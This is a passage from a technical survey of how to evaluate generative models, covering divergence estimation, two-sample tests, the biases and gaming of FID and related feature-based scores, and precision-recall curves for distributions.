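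Averaging over tokens can also hide a serious error. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that if a common type of transformer copies some arbitrarily long bit strings correctly and with near certainty, it must fail to copy other strings for which its log-perplexity is close to zero. They tested a small transformer and the language model Gemma 3 4B on strings of zeros and on the same strings with a final 1. As the strings got longer, the models' chance of copying the final 1 collapsed, but the log-perplexities of the two kinds of string converged. If a model gives the correct last bit a probability of 0.001, its log loss on that bit is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.007 nats per bit to the average over a string of 1,000. Similarly, a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a document of 10,000 tokens, so a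 tiny value per token doesn't guarantee that whole documents are hard to distinguish.

Veličković and colleagues also show that perplexity can favour a less accurate model. A model that answers yes-or-no questions with 99.9% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.69 nats. A model that answers with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a loss of 0.61. The loss ranks the two models correctly by KL, because the overconfident model's probabilities fit the data worse, but this ranking is a problem for anyone who wants correct answers.

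### When the observer knows both distributions

Some published sample sizes look far more favourable, because they answer an easier question. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, consider an observer who knows P and Q exactly and has to decide which of them produced a batch. If their JS divergence is $d$ bits, the best rule, which compares the probability of the whole batch under each, has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ once the batch contains

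$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{d\,\ln 2}$$

items. For the model that never draws a bird, $d$ is 0.156 bits, so 28 pictures are enough for an error of 5%. The actual number is 9, because the bound covers every pair of distributions with that divergence.

Their other bound, $2\ln(1/\varepsilon)/d^2$, is for an observer who classifies each item separately and takes a majority vote. The vote ignores the strength of the evidence, so a bird, which proves that the batch is real, counts no more than a dog. The proof also assumes that the classifier errs equally often on real and generated items, and the bound can fail otherwise. For the model that is perfect except for 1% smudges, the best classifier of single pictures calls everything except a smudge real, so the majority vote will almost always be "real", however large the batch.

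Aiyer and colleagues instead allow P to be any distribution, including one that matches neither model. In the example of the hidden half, an observer who knows which half of the $10^{18}$ pictures P might be confined to needs only four pictures to decide between the two cases with an error of about 3%. An observer who doesn't know the half needs on the order of a billion, enough for repeats to become likely. The bounds of Richter and colleagues therefore give the number of samples needed for a known JS divergence, but not a way to estimate an unknown one. Aiyer and colleagues leave open which f-divergences are evaluable in general.

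### Estimates from a trained critic

The most direct way to estimate a divergence is to treat each sample as a distribution and compare the two. This is useless for photographs. Two batches of real photographs normally have no picture in common, so the TV between them is 1 even though both came from P. The Wasserstein distance is smaller when the pictures are similar, but Bischoff and colleagues note that its estimates are biased and approach the true value exponentially more slowly as the number of dimensions grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that a moderate sample from a high-dimensional Gaussian can give accurate values for many simple averages and still be far from the Gaussian in TV or Wasserstein distance. If researchers compare only averages that a neural network of limited size can compute, the number of samples needed grows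 with the number of parameters instead.

A trained critic turns this idea into an estimate. Every f-divergence has a variational lower bound,

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) \ge \mathbb{E}_P[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f^*(T(x))],$$

where the critic $T$ is any function that gives each item a number in the permitted range, and $f^*(t) = \sup_u\,(ut - f(u))$. The bound follows from this definition, because $f(u)\ge ut - f^*(t)$ for every $t$. Setting $u = P(x)/Q(x)$ and $t = T(x)$ and averaging over Q gives the result. The right-hand side contains only averages, so researchers can estimate it from samples without knowing P or Q as formulas. They train the critic to make it as large as possible.

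For KL, $f^*(t) = e^{t-1}$, and the best critic is 1 plus the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For KL(Q‖P) with the birdless model, this critic assigns 1 to cats, $1+\ln 2$ to dogs and an arbitrarily low number to birds. The first average is 1.347 and the second is 1, so their difference equals the true divergence of 0.347 nats. If the critic's output can depend only on whether a sample is a cat, the largest possible difference is zero.

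Adversarial training uses a critic $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, the discriminator, which tries to maximise

$$L(D) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln(1-D(x))].$$

Each item contributes $P(x)\ln D(x) + Q(x)\ln(1-D(x))$ to $L$, which is largest when $D(x) = P(x)/(P(x)+Q(x))$ for every item. Substituting this gives $L = 2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)-\ln 4$, with JS in nats. For the birdless model, the best discriminator outputs ½ for cats, ⅓ for dogs and 1 for birds, and $L$ is −1.170. Adding $\ln 4$ and halving gives 0.108 nats, or 0.156 bits, which matches the direct calculation. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and colleagues, 2018) proves that no other discriminator reaches the maximum if Q has positive density everywhere.

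A suboptimal discriminator gives a lower value. One that always outputs ½ gives $L=-\ln 4$ and an estimated JS of zero, whatever P and Q are. A low value may therefore mean that the distributions are close, that the discriminator is poorly trained, or that it is too small, as in the result of Arora and colleagues.

Estimates can also be too high if researchers train and score the critic on the same samples. A large enough critic can memorise which items are real and give them enormous values, even when P equals Q. Scoring the critic on fresh samples avoids this, but for KL the average of $e^{T-1}$ may depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the sample.

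McAllester and Stratos prove that no critic design can remove this obstacle. Even if researchers know P completely, no method that is reliable for all distributions can use $N$ samples from Q to guarantee that KL(P‖Q) is above $\ln N$. The reason is that $N$ samples cannot reliably distinguish Q from a mixture that draws from P with probability $1/N$ and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every item at least $1/N$ of its probability under P, so the KL divergence of P from the mixture is at most $\ln N$. But at least a quarter of the time, $N$ samples from the mixture contain no draw from P, and they then have the same distribution as samples from Q. A method that often guaranteed more than $\ln N$ for Q would therefore be wrong too often for the mixture.

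With a million samples, $\ln N$ is 13.8 nats, so the guaranteed lower bound on the KL divergence from photographs can't exceed 13.8 nats, even for a model that produces only white noise. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for the usual case in which researchers have only samples from both distributions. An estimate above $\ln N$ can be correct, but it isn't guaranteed.

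### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks only whether the samples are compatible with the null hypothesis P = Q. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) defines the two standard measures of such a test, level and power. The level is an upper bound, often 5%, on the probability of rejecting P = Q when it is true. The power is the probability of rejecting P = Q when the two distributions differ in a particular way. Tests can often guarantee their level at any sample size, but their power depends on the unknown difference between P and Q.

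A permutation test can turn any measure of difference into a two-sample test. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute the measure, such as MMD, between the real and the generated sample.
2. Pool the items, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes and compute the measure again.
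3. Repeat this many times to see which values occur when the labels mean nothing.
4. Reject equality if the original value is higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

The classifier two-sample test trains a classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If P equals Q, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 test items, half of them real on average, accuracy exceeds about 52.6% by chance only 5% of the time, so a higher value is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that P equals Q. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the classifier's output, like a discriminator's, estimates $P/(P+Q)$ and therefore also gives an estimate of $P/Q$, which is the best basis for any test. Scientists can also give the classifier extra inputs that they know are hard for a generative model to reproduce.

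The test's power can be very low even with the best possible classifier. For the model that draws 51% cats instead of 50%, that classifier's accuracy is 50.5%. A test on 1,000 items would detect the difference only about 9% of the time, and reaching 95% power would take about 108,000 items.

Classifiers used in practice are usually worse than the best possible one. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The best possible classifier could tell the two distributions apart with 65% accuracy, but a neural network with too few samples or hidden units scored about 50%, the accuracy expected if the distributions were equal. They warn that developers can make their model look more realistic by putting too little effort into the classifier.

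Good classifiers can also combine many differences that are each hard to detect. If Q is a standard Gaussian with every coordinate shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best possible accuracy in telling it from the unshifted Gaussian is 55% with one coordinate, 89% with a hundred and almost 100% with a thousand.

### Loss of power in high dimension

The error in estimating MMD shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, with a bound that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Reddi and colleagues show that MMD tests can still work poorly on high-dimensional data, contrary to what many researchers concluded from this bound, because the value the test has to distinguish from zero can shrink as the dimension grows.

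Whether the power of an MMD test falls as the dimension $d$ grows depends on how P and Q change with $d$. Suppose P is a standard Gaussian and Q is the same distribution with every coordinate shifted by 1. The KL divergence is then $d/2$ nats, so P and Q become easier to tell apart as $d$ grows. Earlier experiments used this example and found little loss of power. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps KL constant, for instance by shifting only the first coordinate, which gives 0.5 nats in every dimension. With KL held constant, the power of the MMD test fell with dimension for every kernel width they tried.

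The reason is visible in the formula. With the kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/d)$, whose width grows with the typical distance between items, the squared MMD in this example is

$$2\left(1+\frac4d\right)^{-d/2}\left(1-e^{-1/(d+4)}\right).$$

| Dimensions | Squared MMD | KL in nats | Best accuracy on one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.5 | 69% |
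| 1,000 | 0.00027 | 0.5 | 69% |

An observer who knows which coordinate differs can detect the difference equally easily at any dimension $d$. The kernel, however, weighs all coordinates alike, so the one that differs has less influence as $d$ grows. The random scatter of the estimate also shrinks, but more slowly, so the number of samples needed for the same power grows roughly as $\sqrt d$.

Bischoff and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment with 10,000 samples and up to 1,000 dimensions. Only the classifier test consistently detected the shift. MMD and a version of the Wasserstein distance based on one-dimensional projections eventually showed no difference. Theis cites the loss of power as a reason to doubt that MMD can find defects in images of reasonable size without very many examples. *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (2026) also reports a significant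 loss of power for an MMD-based test on high-dimensional data.

But high dimension doesn't make every test weak. *PTED* (2026), which presents a two-sample test for scientific and generative models, notes that a large discrepancy in a single coordinate may be mistaken for chance. Yet the test detected even a small amount of noise added to handwritten digits, and on some problems perhaps no current generative model can pass it. Projecting the data onto the fewer dimensions in which they actually vary can restore power, but the test then can't detect differences in whatever the projection removes.

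### Failing to reject equality

When a test doesn't reject equality, the distributions may be equal, or the test may have had too little power to detect a difference. A researcher could also easily get this result on purpose by using a smaller sample, which makes rejection less likely.

In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) propose tests whose null hypothesis is that the discrepancy between P and Q is at least as large as a margin the researcher chooses in advance. Rejecting it is evidence that the discrepancy is smaller than the margin. A sample that is too small therefore counts against the model, instead of in its favour as in a test whose null hypothesis is P = Q. One version measures the discrepancy by MMD, and another uses the kernel Stein discrepancy, a related measure for comparing a sample with a distribution that has a known formula.

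An equivalence test can support the claim that a divergence is small, but not that it is zero, because the margin must be positive. The claim also applies only to the chosen discrepancy. In the example with $10^{18}$ pictures, suppose someone picked P's half at random. With a kernel whose values lie between 0 and 1, the MMD between P and Q would typically be no more than about one billionth. With enough samples, the model would pass an equivalence test with any practical margin, even though TV is 0.5 and the model draws half of its pictures from outside P's half.

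## Image scores computed on neural network features

Most papers on image generation report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. Few report the tests and estimates described in the previous section. To compute FID, researchers use a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, then compare only the means and covariances of the real and generated features. Both steps discard information, so FID can be zero for two distributions that never produce the same image.

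### How to compute FID

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run each real image through Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs, and keep the 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_P$ of these feature vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_P$, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
3. Do the same for the generated images to get $\mu_Q$ and $\Sigma_Q$.
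4. Insert the results into the Fréchet formula:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\,\Sigma_Q\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance (the version that averages squared distances) between two Gaussians with these means and covariances. Lower scores are better.

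With a single feature, the score reduces to $(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2+(\sigma_P-\sigma_Q)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the network returned 1 for a picture of a bird and 0 for any other picture. In the animal example, the feature then has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433 on the real pictures, while both are 0 for the model that never draws a bird. The score is 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.25. If the network instead returned 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, the score would be zero, because cats make up half of the real pictures and half of the model's.

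The full score depends on 2,048 means and about 2.1 million variances and covariances. For ImageNet, researchers usually compare the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of the whole training set of 1.2 million photographs.

### Sample size and bias

Even a perfect generator would not score zero. The covariances of a finite sample differ from the true ones by chance, and when the true distance is zero, these differences can only raise the score. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, scored random subsets of ImageNet's training images against the full training set:

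| Images in the subset | FID |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 |

They conclude that a low FID is weak evidence that a model has learned the full distribution, since a subset of less than 1% of the training set scores 4.13. The scores are also almost exactly inversely proportional to the sample size, as they would be if they consisted entirely of sampling error. A perfect model would therefore score roughly 0.85 with 50,000 images.

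*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that with $d$ Gaussian features and $n$ generated images, this bias can be on the order of $d^2/n$. The random variation between repeated measurements is much smaller. In one simulation with 5,000 features and 100,000 samples, the true distance was 5. The usual estimate averaged 37.9 with a standard deviation of only 0.014, so repeating the measurement would not have revealed the error.

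The bias also varies between models, so it can reverse the ranking of two models. The paper cites a 2018 example by Bińkowski and colleagues, with exactly Gaussian features, in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

The largest part of the bias is proportional to $1/n$, so researchers can correct for it by computing FID at several sample sizes and extending the trend to an infinite sample. The corrected score is called $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$. For the real subsets above, a straight line in $1/n$ through the first two scores reaches −0.01 at $1/n = 0$, where the correct value is zero. The remaining bias can be large when there are many features. In the simulation with a true distance of 5, the straight-line correction gave −9.1, and a curve with one more term gave 6.9.

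Chen and colleagues' method estimates the successive terms of the error from separate batches and removes them. It gave 4.9. They prove that, in general, no method can reduce the number of samples needed by more than a constant factor. On ImageNet, their version of the two-term correction was about as accurate with 10,000 images as $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ was with 50,000.

Bias can also reward a loss of variety. Suppose that two samples of real images each have total feature variance $T$, and that they score $b$ against each other purely by chance. If all the features in one sample shrink towards their mean by a factor $c$, the Fréchet formula gives roughly

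$$(1-c)^2\,T + c\,b.$$

When $c$ is slightly below 1, the second term falls by more than the first term rises. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, observed this with 2,500 real images in each sample. Shrinking one sample's features by 10% lowered FID from 19.50 to 19.43, so the score improved slightly even though the sample had less variety.

### KID and newer feature spaces

Bińkowski and colleagues also proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) in 2018. It is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the same Inception features, with the kernel

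$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac{x\cdot y}{d}+1\right)^3.$$

With a single feature, KID equals $3(\Delta m_1)^2 + 3(\Delta m_2)^2 + (\Delta m_3)^2$, where $\Delta m_j$ is the difference between the averages of the feature's $j$-th power under P and Q. It therefore compares one more moment than FID. The standard estimate of KID is unbiased, so it averages zero for two samples of real images and can be slightly negative.

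Two later critiques focused on the features rather than the formula. In 2023, Stein and colleagues found that Inception features agree poorly with human judgements of image quality. They recommended applying the Fréchet formula to features from DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels. In 2024, Jayasumana and colleagues reported that stronger distortions of an image can lower FID. Their alternative, CMMD, is an MMD with a Gaussian kernel, computed on features from CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions.

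The choice of network can reverse a ranking. In tests by Vashist and colleagues with 100,000 images per model, the generator RAR-XL had an FID of 1.19 and DiT-XL/2 had 1.92, where lower is better. With DINOv2 features, the same formula gave RAR-XL 263 and DiT-XL/2 109. The DINOv2 score still uses the Fréchet formula, so it also compares only means and covariances.

### Zero without equality

Suppose a feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability for real images and follows a standard normal distribution for generated ones. Both distributions have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, so FID and KID are both zero, apart from sampling error. But the total variation distance (TV) is 1, because a normal variable has zero probability of being exactly 1 or −1. The lowest-order moment that differs is the average fourth power, which is 1 for the real images and 3 for the generated ones.

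Chen proves that this failure can occur for any distribution whose features vary at all and have finite variances, because a different distribution always has the same mean and covariance. If the features are not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is such a distribution. If they are Gaussian, replacing each independent component with a random sign times its standard deviation produces one, as in the example above.

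A Gaussian kernel avoids this problem because it is characteristic, so a population CMMD of zero means that the CLIP features of real and generated images have the same distribution. For the example with 1 and −1, the squared MMD with a kernel of width 1 is 0.044.

Two sets of images can have a score of zero even if their distributions differ, because different images can have the same features. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.57 million bits, while 2,048 features at 32 bits each take 65,536. On average, then, at least $2^{1{,}500{,}000}$ pictures share each feature vector. If a model replaced real photographs with other pictures that had the same features, every score computed from those features would be zero.

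### Noise images that score better than photographs

Chen showed that unrecognisable images can get a better FID than real photographs. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and used gradient descent to adjust the pixels so that the mean and covariance of the images' Inception features moved closer to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images had an FID of 24.7, while a separate set of 512 real photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. In a repeat with CIFAR-10, the optimised images scored 31.1 and the real ones 76.0.

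FID depends on about 2.1 million numbers, the means and covariances of the features. A set of 512 colour images at 64×64 pixels has about 6.3 million adjustable values, so the images can vary in many ways and still match those moments.

One objection is that the comparison is unequal. With only 512 images, almost all of the real photographs' FID of 58.6 is sampling error. The optimised images could avoid much of this error because they were tuned to the reference set, and an exact copy of that set would score zero. Chen acknowledges that the optimised images are not an independent sample. The experiment therefore shows that images can have a lower FID than real photographs without being recognisable, but it does not show that an ordinary generator would produce such images.

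Another of Chen's experiments avoids the objection. It draws feature vectors from an artificial distribution with two clusters, whose mean and covariance match those of CIFAR-10 features in general rather than those of one reference sample. With 2,000 items per sample, FID was 24.5 for the artificial features and 24.3 for real ones. With 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. The larger samples did not separate the scores because the two distributions had the same mean and covariance. However, the experiment did not produce images that have these artificial features.

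Chen proposes a replacement, ZID, a two-sample test that also gives a score. It measures how similar items are within the real group and within the generated group, using one measure based on ranks and two based on Gaussian kernels of different widths. Each measure yields two numbers. The first responds mainly when items resemble their own group more than the other group, and the sign of the second depends on which group is more tightly clustered. Chen combines the six numbers into a score and applies a permutation test to it.

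The optimised noise images had a ZID score of 17.2, higher than in any of 499 shuffles. The real photographs scored 0.86, well within the range of chance. KID was nearly zero for both sets. Because the noise images were tuned to the reference, Chen treats the shuffling result as a description of this case, not a valid p-value. For the artificial two-cluster features, which were not tuned to the reference, the test rejected equality in all 20 repetitions with 2,000 items per sample.

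In a broader comparison with 200 items per sample, Chen altered real features in eight ways, such as shifting them, reducing their spread or making them skewed. ZID detected each kind of change at least 70% of the time, while each of the twelve existing methods fell well below that rate for at least one kind. ZID scores are comparable only at the same sample size. Because the test works on features, it also cannot detect a difference that the network has removed.

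### A generator trained on FID

An optimised set of noise images is an artificial case, but developers can also train a generator to lower its own FID. This is difficult because FID needs tens of thousands of images, and a training step can usually process only about a thousand. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) solves this by keeping a running average of the feature statistics over many steps and passing gradients to the generator only through the latest batch. For the model pMF-B, training with FID computed from single batches of 1,024 images raised its FID from 3.31 to 3.84, while training with the running average lowered it to 0.81.

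The FID of a larger model, pMF-H, fell from 2.29 to 0.72, below the 1.68 of the 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set. During this stage of training, the generator received only the means and covariances of real images' features, not the images themselves.

A generator can get a lower FID than real validation photographs because FID measures closeness to the training set's statistics, and the photographs are a separate sample that nobody adjusted to match them. Similarly, the average height of fifty random people will differ a little from the national average, but someone who chooses fifty people to match it can get much closer, though the chosen group can still be unusual in other ways.

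Sampling error makes the difference look smaller than it is. Vashist and colleagues measured the same kind of FID-trained model with 100,000 images and got 0.39. If the two measurements are comparable, extending the trend to an infinite sample gives about 0.06, so most of the 0.72 is sampling error. Sampling error seems to explain only about half of the 1.68 for the validation photographs, which suggests that their features differ slightly from those of the training set.

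To check whether the gain carried over to other features, Yang and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance in six feature spaces. In each, they divided the model's distance from the training set by that of the validation photographs, so real photographs score 1 by definition. The results for pMF-H were as follows:

| Feature space | Before | Trained on Inception | Trained on Inception, MAE and SigLIP2 |
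|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2 | 5.43 | 3.58 | 1.74 |
| MAE | 6.25 | 3.42 | 0.35 |
| SigLIP2 | 15.33 | 10.81 | 2.46 |
| CLIP | 11.68 | 10.27 | 5.77 |
| Average | 6.87 | 4.86 | 1.89 |

The model with an FID of 0.72 is on average 4.86 times as far from the training set as real photographs are. Training on three feature spaces lowers the average to 1.89 and raises FID only slightly, to 0.77. It also roughly halves the ratio for CLIP, which was not one of the three, so the improvement extends beyond the features used in training. But the remaining gap is largest for CLIP, which the average does not show.

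The Fréchet formula gives a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 means that the fitted Gaussians are about 1.4 times as far apart. Yang and colleagues instead interpret it as meaning that the generated images are twice as far away. Ratios below 1 in some spaces can also offset higher ratios in others, so an average of 1 would not mean that the generated images match real ones.

Training on Inception features alone can improve FID while worsening the broader measure, the average ratio. JiT-L, a model that normally needs 50 steps to generate an image, has an FID of 2.59 and an average ratio of 10.73. After Yang and colleagues trained it on Inception features to generate images in one step, its FID was 0.77 but its average ratio was 12.86. In a stress test on another model, with a learning rate 100 times the usual one, FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the average ratio rose to 50.66 and the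 images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

The team also collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who compared grids of nine images for visual fidelity. The voters preferred the models trained on three spaces to the original models, but they preferred real photographs to even the best generator. The votes therefore support the six-space measure over FID alone for judging whether generated images match real ones.

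### Features that change during training

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term "Fréchet hacking" for lowering the target score without improving the images. In one test, they left a generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower its FID when added to every picture. The pattern was clearly visible, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In another test, they continued training a generator on Inception features from step 50,000 to 75,000. Its distance fell by 29.4% in Inception space but rose by 8.5% in CLIP space.

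They blame the fixed feature networks. If an error does not affect these networks' features, the generator gets no signal to correct it, however long training continues. To fix this, they add a network whose features change during training. Training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance and updating this network to increase it. This is similar to adversarial training in a GAN, except that the network outputs a list of features for each image instead of an estimate of whether the image is real.

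The network could increase the distance by multiplying all its features by a constant $c$, which multiplies the Fréchet distance by $c^2$ but reveals no new difference between real and generated images. Gao and colleagues therefore rescale the features at each step so that those of real images have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations, apart from a small correction for stability. For one model, FID was 0.79 with this rescaling and 10.69 without it, compared with 1.00 for the method with fixed networks.

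To test for hacking, they averaged the ratios for the three spaces that neither method uses directly in its fixed training targets: ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. The average fell from 5.46 with fixed networks to 3.20 with the additional network for JiT-L, but only from 2.69 to 2.50 for pMF-H. The additional network clearly reduces hacking for some models, but even the best result, 2.50, is well above the 1 for real photographs.

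In principle, a changing network could remove both losses of information that make a distance of zero uninformative. If the network could compute any feature, a maximum distance of zero would mean that P equals Q. An actual network has a limited size and adjusts its features only a little at each step, so it is a bounded distinguisher, like the discriminator in a GAN.

### What changes the distance

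FID can also rise when individual images get better. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compares images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Using more sampling steps improves the images according to ImageReward, a program that predicts human preferences, but also raises FID.

To find out why, they split the distance by direction in feature space. The Fréchet distance is the average squared distance over which an optimal plan moves features from one Gaussian to the other. If $x$ is a feature vector under the first Gaussian and $T(x)$ is its destination, the part of the distance along a direction $w$ of length 1 is

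$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x-T(x)))^2\big].$$

The contributions from any full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. With 50 sampling steps, FID was 14.6, and one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of it. Lee and Kim compared this direction with a list of photographic concepts and found that it mostly corresponds to simplicity of composition, which ranges from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. The match is good but not perfect (cosine similarity 0.74).

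About two-thirds of the rise in FID from additional steps lay along this one direction. The extra steps made the pictures simpler on average, while COCO photographs tend to be cluttered. The rise in FID therefore reflected a real change, in that the generated pictures had become less like COCO in composition, but it does not mean that each picture had lost quality.

The choice of network also affects which faults most influence video scores. Researchers often score videos with the Fréchet formula on features from I3D, a network for recognising human actions, and this score responds only weakly to flicker. Lee and Kim used distorted real clips to find feature directions that correspond to appearance and to flicker. For clips with a flickering motion blur, the main appearance direction accounted for 33% of the distance computed on I3D features, and the main flicker direction accounted for 2%.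 With the same formula on features from another network, VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 6% and 47%.

A similar score measures the distance between real and generated protein structures. Its developers attributed the gap partly to missing beta sheets, a common structural element. Lee and Kim tested a model that produced no beta sheets in 58% of its structures. But the direction that separates proteins rich in beta sheets from those rich in helices accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, while 66% lay along a direction associated with overly regular structures.

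Improving a model's likelihood does not always lower these scores either. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) averaged the outputs of several diffusion models at each sampling step. This generally improved likelihood, but did not consistently improve FID or KID on small photographs or on faces.

### What defenders of these scores can claim

A high score can still show that generated images differ from real ones. If the exact FID or KID is above zero, the real and generated features have different distributions, and so do the images, because identical distributions of images would give identical distributions of features. An estimated score has to be clearly above the score between two samples of real images of the same size. For example, an FID of 20 is strong evidence of a difference with 50,000 images, but it is about the FID between two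 samples of 2,500 real CIFAR-10 photographs each.

FID is also good at detecting some important faults. Chen removed two of the ten categories from a set of CIFAR-10 images and compared samples of 200 using permutation tests with a 5% false positive rate. A test based on FID detected the omission 93% of the time, compared with 88% for KID and 85% for ZID. If a model never drew birds, FID would very likely reveal it, as long as the network's features distinguish birds from other animals.

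The scores also take little computation and need only samples. Lee and Kim, despite their criticism, say that single numbers encourage progress by making models easy to compare. Training directly on the scores can improve a generator, as the votes for the models trained on three feature spaces show. Yang and colleagues nevertheless say that their average over six feature spaces should not replace human evaluation, because it compares only means and covariances and depends on the choice of networks.

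The most extreme failures came from deliberate attempts to lower the score, so defenders can reasonably trust a score more if nobody has optimised it. That condition is hard to meet with FID, because even developers who never train on it have used it for years to choose designs and settings. Yang and colleagues compare this to slow, collective gradient descent. A score from a network that played no part in training or selection is stronger evidence, but only until developers start choosing models by it.

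## Separating realism, coverage and copying

A generative model can produce implausible items, leave out part of the real variety, or repeat items from its training set. A single score does not separate these faults. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compared two celebrity-face generators whose Fréchet Inception Distances (FIDs) were nearly equal, at 65 and 62. One produced reasonable faces but too many dark pictures, while the other produced more varied pictures with more visible defects.

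### Precision and recall for distributions

Sajjadi and colleagues describe a model by two quantities. Roughly, precision is the share of the model's output that matches part of P, and recall is the share of P that the model reproduces. Formally, Q has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ if P and Q have a common component $\mu$ such that

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q.$$

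All the symbols $\mu$, $\nu_P$ and $\nu_Q$ stand for distributions. The first remainder, $\nu_P$, is what the model misses, and the second, $\nu_Q$, is what it produces in excess. Different choices of $\mu$ give different pairs of values, so the result is a curve. For every positive number $\lambda$, it has a point with

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_x \min\big(\lambda P(x),\, Q(x)\big), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

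For the model that never draws a bird, $\lambda = 1$ gives a precision and a recall of 0.75, and $\lambda = 2$ gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Precision can reach 1 because every picture the model draws could have been a real one. But $\mu$ must then equal Q, which is half dogs, and dogs make up only a quarter of P, so $\mu$ can cover at most half of P. If half of the model's dogs count as surplus instead, precision falls to 0.75 and recall rises to 0.75, which covers everything in P except the birds.

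Compare this with a model that matches P except that a quarter of its pictures are meaningless smudges:

| | No birds | A quarter smudges |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance (TV) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highest precision | 1 | 0.75 |
| Recall at that precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| Highest recall | 0.75 | 1 |

The precision-recall curves distinguish the two models even though TV can't. TV can also be read from each curve, because precision and recall both equal $1-\mathrm{TV}$ at $\lambda = 1$.

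A precision-recall curve includes the point where precision and recall are both 1 only if P equals Q. The highest precision and the highest recall, taken separately, are weaker evidence that the distributions match. The highest precision is the probability that Q gives to items P can produce, and the highest recall is the probability that P gives to items Q can produce. A model that draws cats, dogs and birds in proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 draws too few cats, but both of its highest values are 1 because it produces the same kinds of animal as P.

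Sajjadi and colleagues compute Inception features for real and generated images, sort the images together into 20 clusters, and compare the share of each set that falls in each cluster. They tested the method with real images from five CIFAR-10 categories as P and from one to ten categories as the "generated" set. The sets with four and six categories had similar FIDs, but the first lost recall and the second lost precision. Because the method compares only cluster shares, it can't detect differences within a cluster.

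A trained classifier can replace the clusters. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) connected the curve to the errors of a classifier that labels an item real when $\lambda P(x)$ exceeds $Q(x)$. The precision $\alpha(\lambda)$ is $\lambda$ times the share of real items that this classifier labels as generated, plus the share of generated items that it labels as real. No other classifier has a lower total, so a poorly trained one makes the model look better than it is by overstating its precision. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses classification to estimate the whole curve and proves an upper bound on the estimation error.

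### MAUVE and divergence frontiers

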